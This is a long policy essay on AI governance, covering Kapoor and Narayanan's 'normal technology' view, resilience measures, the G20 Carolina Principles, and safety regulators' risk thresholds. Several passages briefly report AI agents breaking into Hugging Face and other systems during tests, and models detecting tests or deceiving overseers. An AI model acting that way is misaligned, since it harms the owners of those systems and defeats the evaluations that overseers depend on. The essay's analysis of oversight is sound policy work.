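Many organisations have published the code, data and methods they used to train capable models. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training, so inspectors have to watch more and smaller data centres. Criminals can also ignore licensing rules. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Even with that bottleneck, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan see no similar bottleneck in AI, and they put publicly available models at most a few months behind the best ones.

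Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government that keeps trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading will need more and more power. Export controls on chips, which they consider a modest measure, do little to stop the spread, so the government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

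They also appeal to history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill to make it a crime to post bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the history is mixed. After a wave of terrorist dynamite attacks, Americans accepted a large expansion of government surveillance.

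Even successful enforcement would create problems, including single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this danger with the worms of the 2000s, which spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research needs. A government that had relied on keeping a model secret would be badly prepared if somebody stole it.

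They also argue that centralised control can lead developers to give AI systems more power. For example, a developer that doesn't trust users might let a chatbot read their search history to judge whether a request is malicious. The chatbot then has more private data and makes more decisions by itself, both of which people who fear loss of control want to avoid.

These arguments work better against attempts to stop a capability from spreading than against a halt to developing it, since nobody can steal a model that hasn't been built. The point about enforcement also applies to a halt. If American companies stopped for a year, developers a few months behind them would catch up and could keep going, unless their own governments stopped them too. That is a reason to expect a halt to fail, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller.

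In their 2024 AI as Normal Technology essay on probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is a claim about the probability of extinction, which they say nobody can estimate. They can support it by describing how restrictions would backfire, but people who expect a catastrophe also describe how it would happen. By 2026 they were more guarded, granting that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

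### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse its risks in advance or take precautions against them, but both require knowing roughly what the risks are before people use the technology. They can make companies liable afterwards, which works badly when nobody can prove what caused the harm. Or they can build resilience by acting now to limit later damage, even from events they haven't foreseen. The aim is to make harm less severe or to prevent a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, from causing any.

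The "normal technology" writers also prefer resilience because they think defences against misuse belong outside the AI model. A criminal who wants to trick an office worker into giving away a password can ask a model for a friendly, persuasive email. The model cannot distinguish this from a marketing department's request, so refusing both makes it less useful to honest people, while accepting both helps the criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. Alexander and his colleagues agree that this works for ordinary crime but doubt that it would stop an adversary much more capable than the defenders.

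The 2025 essay sorts the measures into four groups:

| Group | Examples | If AI becomes a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to defend and to make policy | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still useful |
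| Preparing for specific harms | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, incentives for defenders to use AI | Still useful |
| Spreading out AI and its oversight | More competition, including open models, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

Suppose an AI system in one hospital recommends a dangerous dose. If the hospital must report the mistake, others that use the same system can check theirs before a patient dies. Incident reporting is useful whether or not AI stays a tool, and so are legal protections for researchers who look for flaws in a company's model without its permission. Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on them.

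The "normal technology" writers admit that measures to spread out AI could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend these measures only "cautiously" and want governments to be more prepared to change course if AI develops differently. Open models are therefore no more robust a policy than licences. Licences might help against a superintelligence but do harm if AI remains a tool, while open models might do the opposite. Anyone who prefers open models must either think AI is more likely to remain a tool or have some other reason to disfavour restrictions.

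Changing course would also be difficult, because no government can recall every copy of a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government would have to change its policy before a dangerous model was released. A legislature can at least repeal a licensing law, although Kapoor and Narayanan expect licensing powers to grow once governments have them.

Some of the "no regret" measures restrict people too. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, but a company has to spend money on transparency reports and may have to reveal information it would rather keep private. These burdens are small compared with those of a ban. But if they satisfy the legitimacy principle, the principle must be a matter of degree, and a mild licensing rule might satisfy it too.

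Paul Ohm, the legal scholar who reviewed their work for Jotwell, thinks they rely too much on resilience. He thinks they should pay more attention to the few companies and investors who profit from AI, because the power of those groups will make it hard to stop harmful uses.

Kapoor and Narayanan find it easy to understand why governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and many people in Washington can block any of these. A president acting almost alone can restrict a few companies. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, because they fall mainly on the companies that create the risk.

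### An argument without a number

Little of this reasoning depends on the risk of catastrophe being low. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the 2025 essay that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, and they call a future in which AI remains a normal technology their median outcome. A median does not show how likely the extreme outcomes are, so a homeowner can expect an ordinary winter and still think there is a 1 per cent chance that the river will flood her house.

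Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to giving a figure in the 2024 essay, when they comment on Lina Khan's. Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described herself as a techno-optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15 per cent. They replied that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable labelling techno-optimist. That implies a threshold of roughly 0.015 per cent for using the label, but they did not offer it as their own estimate of p(doom).

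Their case against restrictions therefore rests mainly on how poorly people have justified their estimates of catastrophic risk. It applies to an unjustified estimate whether the figure is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, but a well-supported estimate of 1 per cent would seriously weaken it, as their concession about credible figures implies. Their support for open models is a partial exception, because it is hard to defend unless one thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, at least for now.

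The "normal technology" writers don't argue that companies will behave well without regulation. They point out that competition made American steamboats, mines and meatpacking less safe until governments made companies pay for the harm they caused. They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Their analysis excludes military AI.

### Whether uncertainty cuts both ways

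Alexander and his colleagues object that if nobody can estimate the risk, it could be much higher than people think as well as much lower. Their example comes from 3 March 2020, early in the COVID pandemic, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One had noticed how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other thought the worst outcomes unlikely because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time, but its members could not say exactly what would stop the virus. Alexander and his colleagues think that Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the second camp's mistake of acting as if being very unsure about a danger meant being safe from it.

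The comparison is partly unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act now. In early March 2020 a government could have bought masks and tests, which would have been useful in any outbreak. It could also have closed schools and borders. Cowen's example shows that doing nothing was a mistake, but it doesn't show which of these responses was right. The danger in his example also turned out to be real, unlike the danger in the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which Alexander and his colleagues mention.

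The objection is stronger when it concerns restrictions alone. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants the restrictions. They would require those people to defend their estimates even against the suspicion that the estimates are too high. Ohm also puts the burden on the people who are alarmed, but he does so because they claim AI will be unlike any earlier technology. An executive who promised that superintelligence would cure nearly every disease within a few years would bear the burden under Ohm's standard but not under Narayanan and Kapoor's, because he isn't asking to restrict anybody.

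A burden of proof determines what to do when neither side can prove its case, but it doesn't make either side's belief more likely to be true. A criminal court acquits a man if the evidence against him is too weak, but a school may refuse to employ him on the same evidence because it has more to lose from wrongly trusting him than from turning him away. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat AI developers as the court treats the defendant. Someone who thinks the developers are endangering everyone's lives will prefer the school's rule, and the lack of good estimates of the risk gives neither side a reason to switch rules.

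In the same footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if people ever argue for restrictive policies on the basis of low estimates, it will become important to examine possible underestimation just as carefully. They imagined this happening in "some strange future world". People who make the tolerance objection already do something like this, since they start from a figure of about 1 per cent and argue that even this risk is unacceptable. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, anyone who assesses that objection should ask whether 1 per cent is too low as well as too high.

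Their standard applies only to people who want restrictions. Someone who argues that ordinary rules are enough because the risk is low does not have to meet it, despite relying on an estimate as much as Hubinger does. If that estimate is wrong, the people harmed may far outnumber the companies that a mistaken restriction would have held back.

### From April 2025 to November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice has changed little since 2025, but they have become more explicit about what would prove them wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that AI causes harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, which gives society many chances to step in. They also argued that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment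 did not seem particularly hard. But they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

In November 2025, the "normal technology" writers published a joint statement in Asterisk with some of their best-known opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want independent audits, published safety measures and stronger protection for whistleblowers, all of which fit the "no regret" groups. They also agree that it would be dangerous if AI progress sped up rapidly and secretly inside a company. The evidence about faster research that Anthropic redacted from METR's 2026 assessment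 is the kind of information they wanted companies to release quickly.

The statement also includes a condition under which Narayanan and Kapoor would abandon their view. If companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, the normal technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything the best human workers can, but faster and more cheaply.

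Kapoor and Narayanan expect jobs to change gradually, largely because adoption is slow. Their May 2026 essay explains that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without first retraining staff, as a hospital would have to. For misuse, they rely on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, but they admit that attackers might have the advantage for a while, which would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

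In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk that July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a sharp break. He and Kapoor then founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Calling AI transformative is consistent with the 2025 essay, which had already compared AI to electricity. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central.

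Kapoor and colleagues oppose two other camps. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI executives in this camp, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share that expectation and so focus on slowing AI down. The second camp wants to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond alignment and nonproliferation.

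The larger change since 2025 is that they pay more attention to recursive self-improvement. They hardly discussed it in the original essay, and they now plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. This result supports the sceptics' doubt about open-ended work and is compatible with METR's finding that AI was speeding up progress on well-specified tasks.

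Such tests matter for their policy advice too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the 2025 guide that people might not know whether a company had built AGI even afterward. If so, a government that waits for strong AGI before changing course may act too late, and it will be unable to recall the open models that companies have released by then. It would need an earlier sign, such as expert reviewers accepting research papers written by AI agents.

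## Which governments rely on sector regulators, and is it because they think the risk is low?

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed to govern new technologies mainly through the laws and regulators they already have. The United States, China and Russia all backed the agreement. The ministers did not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, and governments that favour existing regulators mostly justify the choice by citing growth and competition.

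### What the ministers agreed

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) cover new technologies in general and never mention AI by name. Much of the four-page text concerns research funding, public procurement and "sandboxes", in which a company may test a product under supervision with some rules suspended. On regulation, the ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and to write new rules only where existing law leaves a gap. They also want regulators to consider the drawbacks of delay, "among other factors". For example, a health ministry considering a rule that would delay a diagnostic program by a year should count the patients the program would have helped in that year.

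The final principles contain no pledge to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and neither does the longer G20 statement that the ministers issued with them, but some of the press described a stronger agreement. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the principles call on countries to avoid creating such bodies. A White House official had said before the meeting that the United States would press other members to do this, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the principles favour rules for demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. That is not in the text either, although Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something similar to reporters at the meeting, where he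 called for governments to regulate "practical and actual harm".

The reason the pledge disappeared isn't public. Stan reported that Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, and the European Union would have had trouble endorsing a text that criticised the EU's AI Office.

It is also unclear who agreed. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said "all 20 countries" had agreed. The G20's 21 members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The text lists no signatories and refers only to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". South Africa was probably not among them. President Trump had disinvited it from the American host year, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*, and in October the United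 States also left it out of a meeting of foreign ministers. If every other member agreed, that makes 20, counting the two unions as countries.

The principles are not binding, and each member is to build its own "sovereign" framework, so governments with very different rules could all support them. National leaders will consider formally adopting them at their summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. China has required providers of many public chatbots to register with its internet regulator since 2023, and the European Union has a law devoted to AI. Both can say that their rules fill a gap in existing law.

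Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who hosted the meeting with Lutnick, himself gave an example of a gap. He said commercial drones needed new rules because the old aviation rules did not suit large-scale drone delivery. The aviation regulator could write the new rules because drones are aircraft. The ministers did not say who should act when a gap falls outside every regulator's field.

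### One medical product from start to finish

Sector-based regulation works best for a product with a well-defined use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people with diabetes. It was the first AI product the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

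The maker first had to state the program's purpose. It would screen adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using one model of camera, and show their doctor whether to refer them to an eye specialist or test them again in a year. Because no similar product was on the market, the company applied through a route called De Novo, which the FDA reserves for new devices of low to moderate risk. A device that could easily kill a patient if it failed, such as a pacemaker, must go through a stricter process.

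The company tested the program on 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared its answers with expert readings. The program correctly identified about 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those who did not. So if 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the program will miss about 13 of them and send about 90 others to a specialist unnecessarily. The FDA accepted these errors partly because many people with diabetes do not get a yearly eye examination.

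The authorisation came with conditions on testing, labelling and user training. Other companies could then take a quicker route to market by showing that their products were substantially equivalent to the authorised program.

The FDA's supervision continues after the sale. Suppose a software update makes such a program miss disease in slightly blurred photographs, and a patient loses her sight. Once the maker learns that its product may have contributed to a serious injury, it normally has 30 days to report the injury to the FDA. The maker can recall the faulty version, and the FDA can order a recall if the maker refuses. The update might have needed a new review, because the FDA must clear changes that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022 the FDA has also been able to approve a maker's plan for future changes in advance, which suits software that improves as it is trained on more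 data.

At every stage the FDA knows what the program is supposed to do and which company is responsible for it. It can check the program's answers against experts' answers. If the program fails, it harms patients one at a time, so acting on the first reports can protect the others.

### Where a general-purpose model falls between regulators

The same patient could send a photo of her eye to a chatbot. In American law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a general assistant and does not promote it for diagnosis can stay outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

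If other companies build an eye-screening product and a loan-scoring program on the chatbot's underlying model, a different regulator reviews each product. Neither regulator is responsible for checking whether the model could help somebody design a virus, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The model's developer may release an update that changes hundreds of products in a dozen fields at once, and each regulator will look only for the effects in its own field.

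The gap in sector regulation is widest before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, so there was no patient, borrower or passenger whose regulator could have stepped in. Criminal law is the usual fallback. Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main hacking statute it cites covers people who act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody seems to have told the agents to break in. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for damages.

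A government that accepts the Carolina Principles could treat all this as the kind of gap that justifies new rules. The United States, Britain and the European Union have dealt with it differently:

| Government | AI products in regulated fields | The most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing regulators | Voluntary early access for federal agencies; transparency laws in some states |
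| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, following shared principles | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |
| European Union | Existing regulators, with extra duties for high-risk uses | Binding duties, which the European Commission enforces |

### The United States

The United States comes closest to pure sector-based regulation, and the White House wants to move it closer. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asks Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also asks Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development. If Congress did both, nobody would be writing binding rules for AI development unless Congress wrote them itself or gave the task to an existing agency. The nearest substitute in the framework is a request that national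 security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models.

The White House also wants to prevent states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. That would remove some ordinary regulation, since liability is one of its main tools. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection.

The June executive order added the voluntary early-access scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers might not qualify. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence. It also contains several measures of the kind the "normal technology" writers call resilience, including a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws,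 and help for rural hospitals and community banks to get defensive tools. Officials finalised the testing scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The states have gone further than the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers, with Anthropic's support. A bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

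### Britain and the European Union

Britain chose to rely on existing regulators in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked bodies such as the medicines, financial and communications regulators to apply five shared principles, including safety and transparency, and decided against creating a new AI regulator. Later that year it created a public body to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute, which relies on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. In September 2026 it published the G20 statement on its website and announced no change of policy there.

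The European Union also relies on sector regulators for much of the work. An AI program in a medical device is still covered by the device rules, and the AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI, adds further duties. But the Act regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever people use them for. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data and give technical information to companies that build on the models. A model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

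Binding rules can have gaps too. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and had not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks one reason may be that companies cannot tell which incidents the Act covers. The duty to report depends on how one reads a single definition, and the drafters could not have had many examples of AI agents breaking into other people's systems when they wrote it.

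### The reasons governments give

American officials talk mostly about growth and staying ahead. The March framework's section on regulators is headed "Enabling Innovation and Ensuring American AI Dominance". In the June order, Trump wrote that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that he had called off the signing of an earlier order on 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead. Lutnick credited the Chapel Hill agreement to a shared interest in "innovation as a driver of growth", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The White House has also objected to government oversight of models on free speech grounds.

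The British white paper gave similar reasons, which were to drive growth, increase public trust and strengthen Britain's position as a leader in AI. European legislators wanted both to encourage AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and their explanation of systemic risk included problems of keeping models under human control. After the Chapel Hill meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU was eager to boost innovation but warned of attacks by rogue AI models, and called on governments to prepare for such risks together.

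None of these governments based its policy on a probability of AI catastrophe, and their statements about severe harm suggest, if anything, that they do not think the risk is low. In November 2023 all three signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with China and more than 20 other countries, agreeing that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States signed under President Biden, and the present administration has changed a great deal since, but it also takes some dangers from models seriously. The Star interpreted the June restrictions on two of Anthropic's models as a sign that Washington wanted to keep models capable of powerful cyberattacks from America's adversaries.

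Huang came closer to the argument from lack of evidence when he told reporters not to regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm". But he runs a company that sells AI chips, and the ministers did not include his view in their text.

We can't infer that a government thinks the danger is small from its decision to put growth first, because officials could support that policy for different reasons. Some may privately think the danger is small. Others may think it is serious but expect China to build the same systems anyway, and so believe that restraint at home would give up their country's lead without making anyone safer. Others may never have considered the question.

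The tolerance objection does not apply directly to these governments, because it starts from an estimate of the probability of catastrophe and they have given none. But the G20 ministers want regulators to count what society loses when a technology arrives late, and regulators who do so have to weigh that loss against the technology's risks. If they leave catastrophe out of those risks, the effect is the same as assuming that its probability is zero.

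### The proposals of autumn 2026

The day after the Chapel Hill meeting ended, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI at least until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *US AI Policy Whiplash* (Nair, 2026). The bill had no number and no other sponsors when it was announced.

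Sanders did not give a probability either. He pointed to reports of companies losing control of their technology "with potentially cataclysmic results". Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The bill's main difficulty is its definition. As Nair describes it, superintelligence would include any system that matches or exceeds human cognition across broad domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A model may be better than most people at mathematics and worse at running a shop, so an inspector would have to decide which domains count and how many are enough. The second part is even harder to apply because nobody can safely test that ability directly. The agency would have to infer it from weaker tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests.

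The companies' position changed quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both supported a hands-off approach at Chapel Hill, but on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed in July a body to test the most powerful systems before release. Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* reports that he modelled it on the private watchdog that polices Wall Street brokers under federal oversight.

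Dario Amodei published the most detailed of these plans in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and independent audits, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a training run or a release that it judged too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

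The 60-day waiting period would apply when a company puts an unreleased model to work on its own research. Sector regulators never see this use because they act when a product reaches a hospital or a bank. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the model before it influenced its successor. Whether 60 days is long enough depends on how good their tests are.

Amodei presents his approach as ordinary regulation. In June he wrote that the best comparison for AI, at least for now, was with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and that AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration. He and the White House both appeal to how governments treat other technologies, but they disagree about whether AI is a tool that existing regulators should handle in their own fields or a field that needs its own regulator. The history of aviation gives Amodei some support. Congress created the aviation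 agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The G20 ministers want governments to learn from how mature technologies developed under earlier policies, and in aviation those policies included setting up a new body.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and the regulator would depend on the leading companies for much of its expertise. Agreement among the biggest companies does not remove the worry, since all of them might gain from keeping others out.

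Yet the waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, because that company has the most to gain from using it to build the next one. Congress could also exempt small developers and have the government choose the evaluators. The charge of capture concerns who would profit from the rules, and rules that enrich Anthropic might still reduce the risk, just as aircraft safety rules can favour large manufacturers and also protect passengers.

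Reports differ on how others received Amodei's plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A day later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Both reports can be right, because a rival can want limits without supporting the ones Amodei proposed. OpenAI's leaders, for example, asked that companies prove their safety measures before they build more capable systems.

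In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress elected in November want stronger AI rules. But Trump could veto them, and Londono expects only a lighter law to survive. Supporters of Amodei's plan or the Sanders-Casar bill would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

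## How much risk do nuclear, aviation and other safety regulators accept?

The tolerance objection depends on how much risk safety regulators accept. Several have published their risk tolerance, the highest risk they accept from an activity. The figures range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, mainly because they measure different things: the yearly risk to one person, the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor, or the hourly chance of one kind of failure in an aircraft.

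### The risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has the most general framework. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. For activities that can kill, HSE sets the boundaries between these classes using individual risk, the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular exposed person.

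Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year unacceptable for workers, except in unusual jobs. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit, such as people living beside a chemical plant. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for both groups. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra 1 in a million increases it by one part in 10,000.

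Between the limits, a company must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. For example, an alarm that costs £50,000, lasts 20 years and prevents one death every 1,000 years on average would prevent 0.02 deaths over its life. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the alarm would be worth about £20,000 and fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company may still have to buy it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not count as "grossly more", especially if the workers' risk is already close to the upper limit.

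HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in work accidents, as did about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related trades. Both rates were far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but employers still had a legal duty to reduce them where they reasonably could. The public's risk from domestic gas was even lower, at about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took action over landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

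Public concern can also lead to strict rules when the level of risk alone would not. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license commercial adventure centres. Regulators normally reserve licensing for activities that could seriously endanger many people, such as making explosives. Officials acknowledged that few people had died in adventure activities, but the public consultation supported licensing.

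### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people could die at once. If 10,000 people live near a factory and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by it, the factory could, on average, kill one resident every century or all 10,000 once every million years. Individual risk is the same in both cases. Societal risk differs, because it measures the yearly chance that an activity kills at least a given number of people in one event.

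HSE's limit for societal risk is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. It applies to a single major industrial activity, such as one company's chemical works or a pipeline across the country. HSE based the limit on a decision about Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a large group of industrial installations stood close to homes. Officials studied the danger, Parliament discussed their reports, and after some improvements ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable.

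Analysts often extend the limit in proportion, so that an accident killing 500 people may have at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening each year. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk at any probability. It expects stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm could be irreversible, but attaches no number to either principle.

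### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no numerical safety goals when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. Two inquiries then recommended that it explain more clearly how safe a reactor should be. The Commission issued a policy statement in 1986, and its staff later added working guidelines. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) gives the history of these figures:

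| Event | US guideline |
|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Any large release | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| Death from cancer within ten miles | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer |

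A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The United States has about 94 power reactors, so if each ran exactly at the first guideline, core damage would be expected somewhere in the country about once a century. Most such accidents should harm few people outside the plant, because a thick containment building surrounds the reactor. At that rate, if containment failed in one in ten of these accidents, a release would happen once in 100,000 reactor-years. A release is "early" if it escapes before people nearby have had time to leave.

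The last two rows are the actual safety goals, and the reactor figures are simpler substitutes for them. The Commission chose 0.1 per cent so that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC converts the goals into yearly risks of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. These are 0.1 per cent of the ordinary risks, which are about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500.

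The Commission proposed the stricter figure for "any large release" in 1986 without defining a large release. Its staff spent several years on a definition and concluded in 1993 that any version would be far stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop. For existing reactors, the staff now use the guideline for early releases, but the old figure remains in the policy statement.

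None of the American figures limits how many people one accident may kill. The two health goals protect an average resident and would be the same whether a hundred or a million people lived nearby. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then have counted as about 4,000 deaths. The Commission left this out of its final goals. It also set no goal for contaminated land, although its staff pointed out after Chernobyl that contamination can be one of the largest costs of an accident.

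Some targets are stricter. Canada's regulator asks designers of new plants to keep core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and large radioactive releases below 1 in a million. American reactor designers adopted the same goal for core damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised them in 1990 but declined to make the goal a requirement.

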